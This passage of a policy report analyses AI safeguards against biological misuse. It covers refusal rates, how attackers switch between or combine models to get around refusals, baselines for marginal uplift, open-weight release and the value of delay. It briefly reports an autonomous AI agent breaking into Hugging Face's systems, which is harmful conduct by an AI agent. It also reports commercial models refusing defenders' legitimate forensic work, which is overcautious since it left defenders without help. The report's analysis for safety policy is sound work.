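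Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe what a biological threshold should look like. Experts would estimate a model's uplift at each stage, with margins of uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The threshold might be crossed when there was at least a 10% chance that the model doubled an attacker's chance of success, provided much of the uplift came at the acquisition, preparation and delivery stages. The threshold would then include the standard of proof, so companies could no longer choose that standard case by case. The expert estimates for the practical stages are still missing.

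### Making safeguards comparable

Companies could report their safeguards in a comparable way even without agreeing on a threshold. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk and including how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends that they report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.

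GovAI wants a separate report for each major way of using a model, since one model may have different safeguards for different customers. Separate reports would suit pairs like Fable and Mythos. Companies would also explain how safeguards get stricter as uplift increases within a single capability level, and how they reassess those safeguards when new evidence appears. Such a report on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would explain why two models with the same label have different protections. The last two recommendations are for trusted-access programmes for vetted scientists, with extra oversight where a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

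For Gemini 3.1 Pro, such a report could have shown what Google's "precautionary mitigations" consisted of. Google's outer software blocked none of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in May, but the company may have relied on account monitoring instead. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover the safeguards on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches overall "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these, so outsiders could judge whether a product's protection is adequate against a particular kind of attacker.

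## Whether low marginal uplift still excuses light safeguards when users can switch models

When one model refuses a dangerous question, the user can switch to another that answers it. This is called substitution, and it complicates the case for lighter safeguards on weaker models. That case usually rests on a weak model adding little beyond what the best available model provides. But an attacker can't use the best model if it refuses, so the weak model should be compared with whatever the attacker can still use, such as a search engine. In the earlier bacteria example, the weaker model added nothing beyond the best model but 10 points beyond a search engine. A weak model's marginal uplift can therefore rise when developers of stronger models tighten their safeguards, even if the weak model itself doesn't change.

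### What several models answer between them

Marshall and colleagues used their BioTIER results to calculate how many of the 398 dangerous prompts an attacker could get answered by switching between models. They counted a prompt as answered if a model answered it in at least four of ten runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model, answered 379 by itself. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. None of the 52 models answered the remaining ten.

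Anyone who already has DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore gains at most nine more answers from all the other models combined. DeepSeek could make a similar argument, since any one of Mistral's models would still answer about nine prompts in ten without DeepSeek-V3.1. Each permissive developer can truthfully claim that its model barely affects what attackers can find out. Together, though, these models make most of the stricter companies' refusals ineffective. Claude Opus 4.8 refuses 95% of the dangerous prompts, but a user can get nearly all of those answered by other models.

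Some of those answers come from other frontier models. Marshall and colleagues combined the July results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that at least one of the four answered about 60% of the prompts. Opus 4.8 answered no prompt that the other three all refused. So for more than half of the prompts, an attacker whom Claude refuses can get an answer from another frontier model instead of a weaker one. The permissive models matter most for the roughly 150 prompts that all four refused and some other model answered.

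### The invented example with two models

In the earlier example, 20 groups a year attempted a biological attack, and each success killed 10,000 people. An unprotected frontier model added 800 expected deaths a year, and an unprotected weaker model added 100. Now suppose both models are available, and attackers turn to the weaker one only if the frontier model refuses.

If the frontier model has no safeguards, all 20 groups use it, and safeguards on the weaker model prevent no deaths. If the frontier model blocks 90% of attempts, two groups still get its help, adding 80 expected deaths, and the other 18 switch to the weaker model, adding 90 more. Blocking 90% of attempts on the weaker model too would cut those 90 deaths to 9, and the total from 170 to 89.

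| Attempts blocked by the frontier model | Deaths added by AI if the weaker model is unprotected | Deaths added by AI if the weaker model blocks 90% | Deaths averted by protecting the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 50% | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| 90% | 170 | 89 | 81 |
| 99% | 107 | 18 | 89 |

The weaker model is the same in every row, but safeguards on it would prevent more deaths as the frontier model's safeguards improve. In the last row, the unprotected weaker model accounts for 99 of the 107 added deaths. A developer that could once justify light safeguards because stronger models would answer anyway has to justify them again after those models start refusing.

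It is hard to say which row best matches the real world. Claude's refusal rate suggests the third or fourth. But attackers can choose among several frontier models, and the four flagships together refused only about 40% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, which would put the industry nearer the second row. Still, an attack needs answers to many questions, so refusing 40% of them could stop more than 40% of attempts.

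The frontier model's safeguards are also less valuable when attackers can switch models. With no other model available, the safeguards would avert 720 deaths a year. If attackers could switch to an unprotected weaker model, the safeguards would avert 630, which is still most of the benefit because the weaker model is much less dangerous. But if the weaker model improved enough to raise an attacker's chance of success to 0.4%, compared with 0.5% for the frontier model, the frontier model's safeguards would avert only 180. Other companies' light safeguards therefore reduce the benefit of a strict company's safeguards more as their models catch up.

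### How easily attackers can switch

The example assumes that every attacker the frontier model blocks knows about the weaker model and moves to it. Williams and colleagues doubt that this always happens. An attacker may not know which model is most helpful and may use a famous one. If only half of the 18 blocked groups switched, the unprotected weaker model would add 45 deaths instead of 90.

A company's safeguards aren't pointless if many of the attackers they block would give up or never look for another model. This weakens a common excuse for permissive developers, that attackers would go elsewhere. The excuse is least convincing for a well-known product, whose users include people who have never heard of the alternatives.

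Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases but may be harder from a closed model to an open-weight one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, whose weights the company published in July 2026. Few attackers own that much hardware, but others could use a company that hosts the model. Price is unlikely to stop them from switching. Commey cites AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper model may also be less likely to succeed.

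Instead of switching models, attackers can combine them. Williams and colleagues warn that two models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either could alone. Suppose an attack has ten steps. A strong model gives the attacker a 90% chance of success at each of nine steps that look harmless, but refuses to help with the tenth, where the attacker's unaided chance is 10%. With the strong model alone, the whole attack has about a 4% chance of success. With only a weaker model that gives a 70% chance at every step, it has about a 3% chance. Using the strong model for the first nine steps and the weaker one for the tenth raises the chance to about 27%. Testing the weaker model alone would therefore badly underestimate how much it contributes.

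### When the weaker model's answers are wrong

These calculations assume that the weaker model gives attackers some help. If its answers are wrong or too vague to use, an attacker gains nothing by switching to it. In the example, the 18 blocked groups would then do no better than without AI, and the total would be 80 added deaths whether or not the weaker model had safeguards. Bad advice might even set an attacker back, as when novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial received wrong DNA sequences and did not notice.

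BioTIER can't settle this, because Marshall and colleagues did not check how many of the 388 answers were correct. They warn that a 96% refusal rate matters far less if a *comparably capable* model with a 6% rate is easily accessible, but DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the 6% rate, is much less capable than the models with the highest refusal rates.

Low marginal uplift is the best defence a permissive developer has, but it weakens as permissive models improve. Kimi K2.6 answered most of the dangerous prompts, and its general capability is about equal to that of the best models in the Cambridge trial. Those models probably helped novices a little.

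A developer that cites low marginal uplift has to show that its model gives an attacker little help beyond what they could get from the internet, not just that the model is behind the frontier. If it can, light safeguards are reasonable however easily users can switch models.

### Whether to count other companies' models

A developer measuring marginal uplift has to decide whether to include other companies' unprotected models in the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

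The argument for the post-AI baseline is that it describes the world in which the developer has to act. Suppose the example has five equally capable weaker models, all unprotected. If one developer adds safeguards, the 18 blocked groups switch to the other four models, so the developer has spent money and inconvenienced honest users without making anyone safer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a related point about strong models, warning that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

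All five developers can make the same argument, and each would be right that its own safeguards prevent no deaths while the other four models remain unprotected. But if all five protected their models, they could prevent up to 81 deaths a year. They would prevent fewer if the five sets of safeguards missed different requests, since an attacker refused by one model could try another. If the safeguards were independent and each blocked 90% of attempts, 41% of attackers would get past at least one, and the number of deaths prevented would fall to 53. BioTIER suggests that safeguards usually overlap more than that, because strict models tend to refuse nearly everything that more permissive ones refuse.

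Meta's February 2025 policy applied a strong form of this reasoning at its highest threshold, where a model counted as critical only if an attack would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, an attacker denied one could use the other, so neither model would meet the threshold.

A post-AI baseline also rises with every release. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models before OpenAI published it, and the next developer can compare its own model with gpt-oss. Williams and colleagues call this build-up of small steps the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards and several competitors follow to avoid losing business.

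One company's release decision can change the baseline that other companies use to judge marginal uplift. Meta's policy allowed the company to weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it. If Meta released a somewhat dangerous model because its benefits seemed to outweigh its risks, a competitor could cite that model to justify weaker safeguards on a product with fewer benefits.

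In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than any rival it cites, but the least careful developer still sets the minimum. If that developer's model refuses 6% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep its promise with a model that refuses 10%. Most of the protection therefore has to come from OpenAI's separate condition about overall risk.

Such exceptions can also widen. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By October 2024, the policy allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall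 danger and press the US government to act.

Williams and colleagues offer a legal analogy in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable. A court can therefore hold a company responsible even if its own precautions would not have prevented the harm.

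The analogy is stronger on blame than on what a lone developer should do, since a precaution that protects nobody is still a waste. A post-AI baseline is right for predicting what one company's safeguards will achieve if its competitors don't change theirs, while a pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether models of that kind are dangerous enough that every developer should safeguard them. A developer that leaves its model unprotected because acting alone is futile should at least support a rule that binds everyone, since its excuse would no longer apply. If it opposes the rule too, it is probably more worried about the cost of safeguards than about whether they would work.

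### Open weights can't be withdrawn

The claim that one company's restraint changes nothing holds only while permissive alternatives remain available. A closed model may not stay permissive for long. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter within weeks, and users had no way to keep the old version. Open-weight models, by contrast, have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Even if DeepSeek trained its next model to refuse every prompt in BioTIER, people would still have copies of DeepSeek-V3.1.

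Low marginal uplift is a riskier argument for publishing a model's weights than for running a closed model with light safeguards, because published weights can't be recalled. As the table above shows, protecting a weak model may prevent no deaths this year but many later, once the strong models have better safeguards. The developer of a closed model can add a filter at that point, but a developer that has published the weights can't, so before release it needs to consider how much the model would help an attacker after every other company has become stricter.

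Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can publish, with little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The most permissive developer at any level of capability can therefore decide for everyone whether a model that capable is openly available.

### What delay is worth

Delaying dangerous capability can save lives even if everyone eventually gets it. Suppose the unprotected weaker model in the example is replaced after six months by an open-weight model as capable as the frontier one. Until then, the frontier model's safeguards prevent 630 deaths a year, or about 315 in total. After that they prevent none, because blocked attackers can switch to an equally capable model. If the new model's developer instead kept it closed and well protected for another year, that would prevent another 630 deaths, as long as nobody else published an equivalent.

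Commey's welfare model asks whom such a delay holds up. It separates skilled attackers, casual misusers, and defenders such as the people who maintain and repair software. When a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers and defenders both look for substitutes, and each group finds them at some average rate. Publishing the weights helps a group only to the extent that it would not have found a substitute by then:

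capability added by release = *q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, *λ* is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and *t* is time in years. With Commey's illustrative rates, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, publishing the model would add 39% of its usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so withholding it would hold back the defenders more.

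Being able to switch models helped the defenders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in 2026. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

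The main counterargument concerns casual misusers. Commey assumes that they make little effort to find substitutes, so publishing a model gives them nearly its full benefit. This assumption may be too pessimistic for weak models in biology, where permissive alternatives are already easy to find. It is more realistic for a model that is clearly better than anything already published.

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with trained safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. The table shows how often each came out best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

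| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Closed | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for the closed policy to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%. The closed policy was best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse did little harm, and in 38.2% when it did the most harm.

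The results are also a poor guide to biological weapons. Commey's evidence comes mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it. A head start helps only if defenders are ready before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives the chance of that as

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which the selected defenders put protections in place, *λ* is the rate at which skilled attackers find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's main case, defenders need about five months on average and get a head start of 1.72 years, so they are ready in time 72% of the time. Biological defences such as vaccines may take much longer. If defenders needed two years on average, the chance would fall to 32%.

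The size of a possible catastrophe matters even more. Commey's formula includes a one-time loss from publishing weights, because they can't be recalled, but whoever uses the formula has to estimate that loss. If it is large enough, keeping the AI model closed is best however quickly attackers find substitutes. Someone who thinks a model could help cause a pandemic would therefore reach a different answer from someone who thinks it adds little, and the formula doesn't show which estimate is right.

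The low score for minimal restrictions is more useful to developers of weak open-weight models. Commey assumes that skilled attackers remove any safeguards in the weights, but that the safeguards still deter 30% to 85% of casual misuse and hinder some legitimate work. On those assumptions, releasing a model without safeguards is best mainly when there is very little casual misuse to deter. The ease of removing trained refusals is therefore a weak excuse for leaving them out.
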